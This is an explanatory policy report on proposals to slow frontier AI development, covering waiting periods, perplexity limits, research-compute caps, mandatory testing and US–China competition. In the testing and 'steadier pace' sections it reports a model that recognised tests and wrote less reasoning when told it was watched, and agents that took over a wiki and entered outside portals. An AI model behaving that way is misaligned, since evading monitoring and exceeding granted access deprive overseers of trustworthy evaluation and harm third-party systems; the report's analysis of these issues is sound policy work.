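Legislators can ease the timing problem by putting the purpose of a rule in the statute and letting an agency update the details. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can change that number without a new law. Under California's more cautious SB 53, a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. The European method is faster, but it gives officials more power and makes their expertise more important. An agency can also loosen a threshold under pressure from industry, so it should have to publish its reasons. The White House review shows how hard it is to judge a threshold that officials keep secret.

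Legislators can also delegate the checking of models. In the "regulatory markets" approach, the government licenses private auditors and inspects their work, and developers must pass an audit. Amodei suggests this as an alternative to a new agency like the one that certifies aircraft. Tests would cover the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed.

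Private auditors can hire experts and change their tests without waiting for a legislature. But developers would choose and pay them, and might prefer lenient ones. Fiefia says Utah's lawmakers are trying to solve this problem for mandatory audits. The government could assign auditors, or remove the licence of any auditor that missed a serious danger. The White House accord has neither protection. Its signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

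A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which forces them to review it. This limits the damage from a rule they wrote too early, so it might also persuade sceptics to accept one sooner. But a useful safeguard could lapse because Congress is deadlocked, and companies might put off expensive changes in the hope that it will. A sunset clause is therefore safer for rules whose value is uncertain, such as a compute threshold, than for a basic duty to report incidents. Sunset clauses could also limit preemption. If a federal law had to override stricter state rules, doing so for one year instead of the three in the House draft would let states respond to new models two years sooner.

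## Rules that would slow development

No American law in force in December 2026 slows AI research much. On November 30, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would deliberately slow it, and OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal within hours. Anthropic, OpenAI and their critics have suggested four main measures: a waiting period before a new model may be used to help build the next one, a limit on how capable models may become, a cap on the compute used for research, and mandatory tests.

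### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlines a law with five elements:

1. Each time a company starts training a new frontier model, or using one internally, it assesses the risks. It also reports serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without any human involvement.
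5. When models reach certain levels of capability, developers may not train or deploy them unless safety and security have improved to match.

The first three would mainly give outsiders better information, while the last two would slow development directly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the government should be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models, as well as their release, under a well-defined administrative process.

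Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. thezvi supports this and agrees with Amodei that liability isn't enough on its own. A company might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain this last belief, and wants him to say whether he'd support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

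### A wait before a model helps build the next

AI companies use their own models for much of their research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems. A ban on all AI assistance would therefore disrupt almost everything the company does. A waiting period would be milder, because researchers could keep using older models.

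Amodei suggests requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable, and may lengthen the wait over time. Safety work is exempt, since the wait would otherwise delay the research it is supposed to help. But a lot of work serves both safety and capability. If a model discovers why a training run went wrong, the next model may improve in both ways. Because the rule is voluntary, Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt.

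*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer use each new model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the model, which is a short code computed from its exact weights. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can later confirm which model the developer filed without ever holding a copy. The testing period might start at ten days and rise to 90 as models become more capable, because some of their faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only in swarms or during long tasks.

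In annawang's version, the developer could keep training the model during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. They would also keep discovering better methods while they waited, and could make a sudden jump when training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could clear a model early for one purpose, such as stopping another AI that was already doing damage.

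The rule would compare each model with the last one to complete its wait. If it covered only large improvements over the previous version, a developer could make many small ones and never wait. The hash shows that a model existed by a certain date, but not what the company used it for. To check that, an auditor would need records of the model's internal use, which embedded evaluators could inspect.

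### How a 60-day wait becomes 126 days

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate its own development. A 60-day wait for each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Research continued during the waits because the company kept working with the best model it already had in use, which was only slightly worse than the new one.

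A simplified calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose a company does research at speed *u* with its newest model and at speed *v* with the previous one. If it must wait *w* days before using the newest, it loses

*w* × (1 − *v*/*u*) days.

If the newest model makes research 3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous model makes it 2.4 times as fast, then *v*/*u* is 0.8. A 60-day wait delays the company by 12 days, because in those 60 days it can use the previous model to do work that would take 48 days with the newest one.

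The company loses time again with every new model. If research speed depends only on the model in use, and rises from *S*₀ to *S*₁ while the rule is in force, the total delay can be no more than

*w* × ln(*S*₁/*S*₀).

With a 14-day wait, a 14-fold increase in research speed gives a maximum of 14 × ln 14, or 37 days. Gould and Bostock's result for that wait is therefore what one would expect if AI eventually made research at least 14 times faster. With a 60-day wait, the same increase gives a maximum of 158 days. Their result is lower, at 126 days, probably because a long wait slows progress itself, so the previous model has fallen less far behind when the wait ends.

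Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two. By this formula, a 60-day wait could add a year only if research became more than 400 times faster. Gould and Bostock found that each day of waiting adds about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, a year's delay would require a wait of roughly six months, and probably longer because each additional day of waiting adds less delay. The AI Futures Project has mentioned a much stricter rule, under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

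Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland's figures are not independent confirmation of Gould and Bostock's result, because both come from the same group's modelling.

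That modelling depends on assumptions nobody can yet test. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They relied heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Their model also assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate and that AI quickly gets better at judging which experiments are worth doing.

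ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed the last assumption. He thinks AI will learn quickly to predict whether a small experiment's result will hold at a larger scale, because developers can measure that. It may learn much more slowly whether the thing they measured was worth improving. Slower progress on this second kind of judgement moved the automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029 in his model. That is a change of 20 months, many times what a 60-day wait would add. It would not necessarily make a wait less useful, since the formula depends on how much faster research becomes and not on when.

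Even a 14-day wait might matter more than Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Lifland's group estimates that the pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Other research continued during the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the few months that usually separate American rivals. A delay can also be useful without slowing research much. The Straits Times reports that this one helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

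### Limits based on prediction

A capability threshold stops developers from building more capable models until they meet certain conditions, whereas a waiting period only delays them. Pachocki (2026) proposed a threshold in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. He wants developers to agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He mentions a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a sufficient advance. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or software check the reasoning that a model writes down as it works.

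He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the text has *N* tokens, and the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that really came next at position *i*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The average of −ln *p* is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 both times would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave it a probability of 1 both times would have a perplexity of 1.

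OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better and perfect prediction scores 0. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further major new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at 0.76. A score of 0.70 would correspond to about 50%.

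Perplexity has an important advantage over compute as a basis for limits, because it falls when a company finds a way to train a better model with the same compute. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), preferred it to compute alone for this reason. Developers can also track perplexity throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit.

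### What perplexity misses

Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, and much recent progress came later in development. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity scores. OpenAI's gains in that period, at least 24 points on Epoch AI's index, came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of those gains.

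The measure would have worked better in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But if developers had to stop at a perplexity limit, they would have a strong incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, though he hasn't specified which ones or how to weight them.

Nobody knows in advance what abilities a model will have at a given score. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's warning that OpenAI might not be testing for the next abilities to emerge. This is a reason to stop before the range where he expects them, but it also means that any number chosen as the limit will be partly a guess. Real text is never fully predictable, so the lowest possible score is above 0, and nobody knows what it is. Near that minimum, progress would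 seem to slow even if very small improvements in the score made a model much more capable.

Comparing companies is harder still. Suppose one company's software treats a certain word as a single token, and its model gives that token a probability of 1/4. Another company's software splits the word in two, and its model gives each half a probability of 1/2. Both models gave the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but a common limit would also need a common text that no developer had trained on. OpenAI measures its scores on its own private code, which outsiders can't check and some models are better suited to than others.

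The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may result from how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that it used little data. He suggests starting with changes between models of the same family, and wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR also hopes they will, and calls perplexity a natural measure for many ways of limiting the pace. Anthropic has said that it prefers tests of capability, but thezvi complains that it hasn't named one.

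### OpenAI's moving ceiling

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30 statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, takes this idea further. It calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI with perfectly human values could slip out of control if it became too much more intelligent than the people overseeing it. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

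Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes two principles for limiting how far AI can surpass people. The ceiling on capability would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still supervise what models do.

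Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They rely on an agreement among developers and give governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants the rules in law. An agreement among competitors not to build better products would also raise the antitrust problem, while a legal duty would not. The two positions are otherwise compatible. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability. Pachocki wants a standard for "what concretely we’d need to achieve before going beyond it", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

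The Institute for Progress's report on automated research proposes setting thresholds by how dangerous the automation has become. Summarizing the report's policies in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that companies past such a threshold get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This would waste less than a halt, but officials would have to decide which research was riskiest. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing research this way outweigh the drawbacks, and recommend only preparing for it.

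### Caps on research compute

Lifland prefers to limit the compute that companies may use for AI research and development, while leaving them free to use as much as they like to serve customers. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for training the final model, so the cap would affect the whole search for better methods. Officials also wouldn't have to judge whether a particular model was safe, which Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment can't yet settle.

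A cap would have to be severe to gain much time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. The Institute for Progress estimates that each halving of compute sets a developer back about 3.25 months, so a cap would have to leave a developer with about a thirteenth of its compute to set it back a year. That estimate covers compute in general, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of a cap on research compute alone.

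Better methods would then weaken the cap's effect. Suppose that without a cap a company's compute grows 2.8-fold a year, the rate in the AI Futures Project's model, and its methods become three times as efficient every year. Capability rises with the logarithm of the product of the two, which grows 8.4-fold a year. If the cap holds compute constant, the product still grows threefold, so progress continues at about half the old pace. If AI then helped researchers improve efficiency ninefold a year, progress would be slightly faster than before the cap.

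This example may be too pessimistic, because researchers with less compute can run fewer experiments, so they should find fewer improvements. The most important unknown about a cap may be how much it would slow efficiency gains. Legislators could lower the cap each year to offset the gains, but they would need a reliable estimate of them. A perplexity limit would not need adjusting for better pretraining methods, because perplexity already reflects their effect.

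Compute is easier to measure than capability, because inspectors can count chips and check electricity use. Separating research from serving customers is harder, because a model that generates training material for the next model is doing much the same computation as one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors would need the company's internal records, and the company would have reason to classify borderline work as serving customers.

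### Tests before training, internal use or release

The effect of a compulsory test depends mostly on when it takes place. Before training, the model doesn't exist, so a developer can assess only its own plans, its security and the risks it expects. A regulator that rejected this assessment would delay every later step, but would be acting on the weakest evidence. Once the model exists, a test required before internal use delays both the model's release and its use in developing later models. This works much like a waiting period, except that the length of the delay depends on the test results.

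Rules that delay a model's release, such as required testing, come too late to slow research much. Companies often use new models for AI research before the public gets them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Delaying only the release also has mixed effects on safety. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, it could help defenders if they got the strongest models before attackers did, but it could also leave society less prepared if a much stronger model then appeared all at once. Biology may favour attackers more than cybersecurity does, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders as much.

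Safety tests have become less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it. When the researchers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A compulsory test would have slowed Astra only if the law treated an inconclusive result as a failure.

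How much required testing slows development depends on whether developers or regulators have the burden of proof. If developers must prove that a model is safe, and nobody knows how, the requirement becomes an open-ended ban. Most models will pass if regulators must instead prove that they are dangerous. thezvi notes that the main laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, and he doubts that making this compulsory would change much unless someone could act on the results. He has the same concern about risk assessments, which he thinks a company could easily game.

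### Too little time, or too much power

The AI Futures Project thinks the rules Amodei proposes would gain far too little time. Lifland supports the waiting period, the tests and the evaluators, but says making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a treaty. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to go further, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

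According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also suspects that the leading companies would write rules to shut out competitors. Fist and colleagues are less hostile to regulation, but they also warn against creating an apparatus that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

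Le Pogam's criticism is strongest against the power to block models. An official who dislikes a company, or wants a favour from it, could always find a risk that its safety report failed to rule out. Lifland admits this power would have "many huge problems" but still prefers it to letting companies judge their own risks. The White House has already delayed models under criteria it hasn't published, so a statute with public criteria and a right of appeal might limit officials' power more than the current arrangement does.

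The same criticism applies much less to a fixed waiting period or a compute cap, because officials would have little to decide beyond whether a company had complied. But fixed rules are easier to work around, and a 60-day wait is too short to satisfy the AI Futures Project. Letting an agency extend the wait substantially, as Amodei suggests, could gain more time, but it would again give officials the discretion that Le Pogam fears.

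The delays below are rough estimates, and they assume that companies comply.

| Instrument | What it limits | Who could measure it | Likely delay | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model to build later ones | Auditors with records of internal use | 126 days to superintelligence for a 60-day wait | Research continues on the previous model; companies relabel work as safety |
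| Anthropic's 14-day trial | The same | Anthropic | 37 days, if it lasts and every developer adopts it | Anthropic can end it at any time |
| Perplexity limit | Results of pretraining | Testers with a common, secret text | Until developers meet the agreed safety condition | Later training improves models without lowering perplexity |
| Cap on research compute | Experiments and training | Inspectors with chip counts and internal records | About 3 months for each halving | More efficient methods; research disguised as customer service |
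| Test before training | New training runs | Regulator or licensed auditor | As long as approval takes | There is no model to test yet |
| Test before internal use | Release and help with later models | Regulator or licensed auditor | Similar to a waiting period of the same length | Models recognise tests; results are inconclusive |
| Test before release | Public access | Regulator or licensed auditor | Little effect on research | The model has already helped to build the next one |

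## What would happen if only the United States slowed

Opponents of slowing down usually predict that "if we slow down, China won't, and they're going to win the race", as Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who rejects the argument, puts it in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The prediction assumes that Chinese developers would advance just as fast if they had less American work to learn from. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that China keeps up by copying, though mtslive's *America First* notes that the same people sometimes make both claims. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American companies might slow everyone without a treaty, though mtslive admits that this is speculation.

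### How much of China's pace depends on America

Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, according to the Hindustan Times. The skier may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. In this comparison, China's progress depends on American progress, while the common prediction that China would overtake the United States assumes that China can advance independently.

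The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose American developers lead by *L* months and then delay their own work by *d* months. If a share *f* of China's pace depends on American progress, Chinese developers lose *fd* months too, and the remaining lead is

*L* − (1 − *f*)*d*.

When *f* is 0, this is the subtraction used earlier, and a year at half speed cuts a seven-month lead to one month. When *f* is one half, the same slowdown cuts the lead to four months. Making every American model a year late would put China five months ahead if *f* is 0, but would leave the United States one month ahead if *f* is one half.

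Nobody has measured *f*. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation recovers half of the lead that American compute should produce, but that measures the size of the gap, not China's speed. mtslive would like to know what proportion of each foreign model comes from the public abilities of American ones, which would be closer to *f*. At first, *f* is probably small, because a developer seven months behind still has seven months of American releases to learn from.

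In December 2026, ChinaTalk tried to work out how Chinese developers would respond to a US slowdown. It credits the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Forethought's Avi Parrack with explaining how the United States might pace AI development, but says nobody had combined their work with the estimates of what China gains by following. It concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, and could therefore regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. It gives separate arguments for rules that slow research and rules that slow only releases.

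### If American companies limit their research

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American companies accept limits on their research compute or on the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, because capability rises only with the logarithm of compute.

The table below uses IFP's figures, in which each halving of compute corresponds to 3.25 months. Applying that rate to research compute alone is an approximation.

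| Research compute given up | American setback | Lead left from 6.5 months if China keeps its pace | Lead left if half of China's pace depends on America |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 month | 5.5 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 3.25 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| 90% | 10.8 months | China leads by 4.3 months | 1.1 months |

Estimates of progress in AI methods give a similar delay from halving a company's compute. The company can still reach a given level of performance by waiting for better methods and more chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long better methods take to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, ranging from six to eight months. If compute also grows 2.8-fold a year, as in the AI Futures Project's model, the company makes up for the halving in about 3.4 to 4 months.

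The setback would be shorter if methods improve faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every two to three months, which would reduce the setback to about two months. But that estimate covers levels that someone has already reached, so it is a better guide to a follower's progress than to a leader's.

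Parrack looks at the speed of research instead. He estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart makes its research something like 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power *α*, then 3.5^*α* = 1.9, so

*α* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

Research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory could use 29% of its present research compute and still match the Chinese laboratory's speed. Parrack suggests that the American laboratory keep twice the Chinese laboratory's compute. Its research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory's, and about 43% of its compute would be free for safety and security.

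With Parrack's exponent, a company that halved its compute would work at about 70% of its former speed and lose 3.6 months of progress in a year. This is close to the 3.25 months from IFP's figures, but the results differ in later years. IFP's relation implies a single setback, after which the company improves at its old pace, while Parrack's exponent implies that it loses another 3.6 months in the second year. A cap lasting several years could therefore set the company back by more than 3.25 months.

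Parrack's figures also give a rough idea of *f*. If American research is 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese laboratory working alone would make only about half a month of progress each month, and China's lag would grow by more than five months a year. Epoch AI's measurements show no such growth, so Chinese developers must be getting the rest of their progress from another source, probably by learning from American models. That would make *f* a little under one half. Because this relies on one researcher's rough estimate, *f* could easily be a third or two-thirds.

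ChinaTalk acknowledges an exception in agentic coding, where China seems to have copied most successfully and is also closest to the American frontier. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the commands the model sends to edit files and run tests. Chinese developers can train on those actions, check the resulting code automatically and continue with their own reinforcement learning. They can also buy access to Claude from resellers that route requests through other countries, and some of these resellers sell their users' questions and the answers as training data.

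Coding is also the skill that AI needs most to help build its successors. Limiting automated research only at American companies would restrict them in the activity that China has the best chance of continuing without help.

### If they hold finished models back

In the second scenario, American companies keep researching and building models at the same speed but test each one for longer before releasing it. Longer testing isn't pacing, but according to ChinaTalk, American regulation is heading this way.

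Suppose learning from American models speeds up Chinese developers by about six months, and American companies hold back every model for an extra six months. Chinese developers then have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, so they may stay about as far behind as before. ChinaTalk expects the real American lead to survive and perhaps grow.

Counting models that American companies have finished but not released, ChinaTalk puts the real lead at nine months, two more than the public one. An extra six-month hold could change this in two ways:

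- If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American releases, the real lead stays at nine months, and the public lead falls to one.
- If Chinese progress depends on them completely, the public lead stays at seven months, and the real lead grows to 15.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow at all. The two-month hold would bring that to 15 or 16 months, so a longer delay would add little more to the real lead. The delay would also protect the lead only against developers who learn from released models. Spies could still steal a model that a company was holding back, and researchers would still change jobs.

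Longer delays would also give customers a reason to consider models from other countries. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that American models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens of input, while GPT-5.5 costs $5. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, and ChinaTalk thinks the revenue they lost during a delay wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies.

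A longer-term danger is that Chinese developers would learn to do without American models. AI Under Heaven quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that China "will forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality. Without American models to copy, other Chinese developers might be pushed to do more original work. Six months is probably too short for that, but a policy lasting several years might produce a more independent rival.

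### An early test in November 2026

No country has slowed its frontier research alone, so there is no direct evidence on how China would react. But American companies' defences against distillation and the November rule on rented chips have begun to cut Chinese developers off from model outputs and computing power they depend on.

The first results suggest that Chinese developers do depend on distillation and overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because distillation had become harder. The chip rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and capacity in China couldn't make up the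 shortfall.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects defences against distillation to slow updates to existing models first, because they affect the later stages of training. He expects the loss of rented chips to affect pretraining and therefore the next generation of models. An American company that held its models back would be doing something like defending against distillation, which suggests that Chinese developers might feel the effect fairly soon.

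This evidence calls for caution. The reports of delays come from unnamed people familiar with the companies. Both measures took effect at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Zhipu also released GLM-5.4 in late November, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times that size. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Losing access to American models is also different from having access to models that improve more slowly.

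### Nine times as many chips

In an October essay, Parrack argues that the United States can pace AI development without losing its most durable advantage, which is a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research. The pacing he has in mind would cap the compute companies use for research but let them keep deploying AI.

If Chinese models caught up, the United States could still run about nine times as many AIs as China, by his estimate of the two countries' compute. He describes these AIs as workers that could do jobs across the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces. The United States could also deploy several AI defenders against each Chinese AI attacker.

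The American advantage grows if China concentrates on research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China spends half a unit on research, it has half a unit left for everything else. An American laboratory can match that research with half a unit, which leaves the United States 8.5 units, or 17 times what China has left. Parrack's figure of 17 counts only one American laboratory. If three each matched China's research separately, the ratio would be 15.

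RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument before anyone had proposed pacing in its present form. It estimated that the United States had 77% of compute capacity and China had 12%, and added that China's shortage of compute would also limit how much AI it could sell abroad.

The argument works well for ordinary economic uses, where nine adequate assistants can do more than one slightly better one, but cyberwarfare may be different. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* raises the possibility that whoever has the best model could hack anyone who relied on a weaker one for defence. Extra copies of the weaker model might not help, because they might all miss the same flaw. Parrack's nine-to-one advantage therefore protects the United States best if it stays close to the frontier, which limits how much of its research lead it can safely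 give up.

### Three ways to lose the advantage

The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China could pool its compute while the United States couldn't. This is plausible given American antitrust law, since Beijing could more easily order its companies to work together. But at a 9 to 1 ratio of American to Chinese compute, an American company would need only a ninth of its country's total to match all of China's. The Hindustan Times reports that each American technology giant has more compute than all its Chinese competitors combined. To pool its compute, China would also have to take chips away from hundreds of millions of users and train one model on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Pooling could eliminate much of a single American laboratory's research advantage, but it would worsen China's shortage of chips for other uses.

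The second objection is that export controls could fail while the United States is slowing down. If China doubled its compute relative to the United States, it would gain 3.25 months by IFP's figures, the same as if American companies halved theirs. Both changes together would shorten the American lead by 6.5 months, which would eliminate the whole measured lead if China's pace didn't depend on America's.

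Enforcing chip controls would instead widen the American lead. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their compute through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. By the same arithmetic, losing both sources would set them back about 2.8 months, almost enough to offset an American decision to halve research compute.

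China is unlikely to lose all access to advanced American chips. Mint reports that middlemen might rent chips in Japan or Kazakhstan, that many Nvidia H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, and that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles. Chinese alternatives may also improve. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. The AI Futures Project expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to remain behind through 2027 and 2028, the years the project considers most important. A slowdown in those two years is therefore safer than one that begins later or lasts much longer.

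Parrack's last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A government could set a cap when China appeared to be seven months behind and later discover that the lag had been four. The obvious precaution is to end the slowdown before the measured lead reaches zero. Keeping three months of a seven-month lead in reserve would allow a four-month delay if China kept its pace, or an eight-month delay if half of China's pace depended on America's.

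### When a steadier pace is faster

The drawbacks of slowing down would be smaller if it also prevented setbacks. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On this view, people who want rapid progress should favour pacing whatever they think about AI's dangers.

Parrack makes a practical case for slowing down, comparing a developer to a distance runner who avoids starting too fast. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. Besides affecting Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

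OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year. A company that avoided them by working 5% more slowly would save time overall, but one that worked at half speed would lose half the year, far more than it saved. Rushing also lost time to failed runs and the cancelled release, but these seem unlikely to add up to six months a year. Parrack's argument therefore supports modest precautions better than a long slowdown.

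If an escaped swarm did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Amodei fears, governments might stop frontier research for much longer than 25 days. The expected harm from haste depends on how likely such an accident is, and there is no reliable estimate.

### The case against slowing alone

The estimates above assume that a month of lead is worth the same at any time. If Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, a month of lead just before it arrives would be worth far more. In "The Free World Must Prevail," part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he also warns that China has a clear path to competing once its leaders take the technology seriously.

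Automated research could turn a small difference in timing into a very large one. Suppose the United States has a four-month lead and forbids its companies to let AI do most of their research. A Chinese developer then automates its research and works five times as fast. In one month it makes five months of progress while the American companies make one, which erases the lead. By the time the US government noticed and changed the rule, China might be well ahead.

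China's dependence on American models would offer no protection at that point. Chinese developers with an AI that could make original discoveries wouldn't need to copy American models, so *f* would fall towards 0 just when the lead mattered most. All the evidence on how Chinese developers follow American ones comes from a period when people still directed the research.

Two things might slow such a breakaway. Automated researchers need chips, and Parrack expects compute to matter more for research speed as AI improves. Phil Trammell, in a piece listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that even millions of virtual researchers would be limited by how well they could divide up work and combine the results. But that limit would also make America's extra chips less useful, so it doesn't clearly favour either country.

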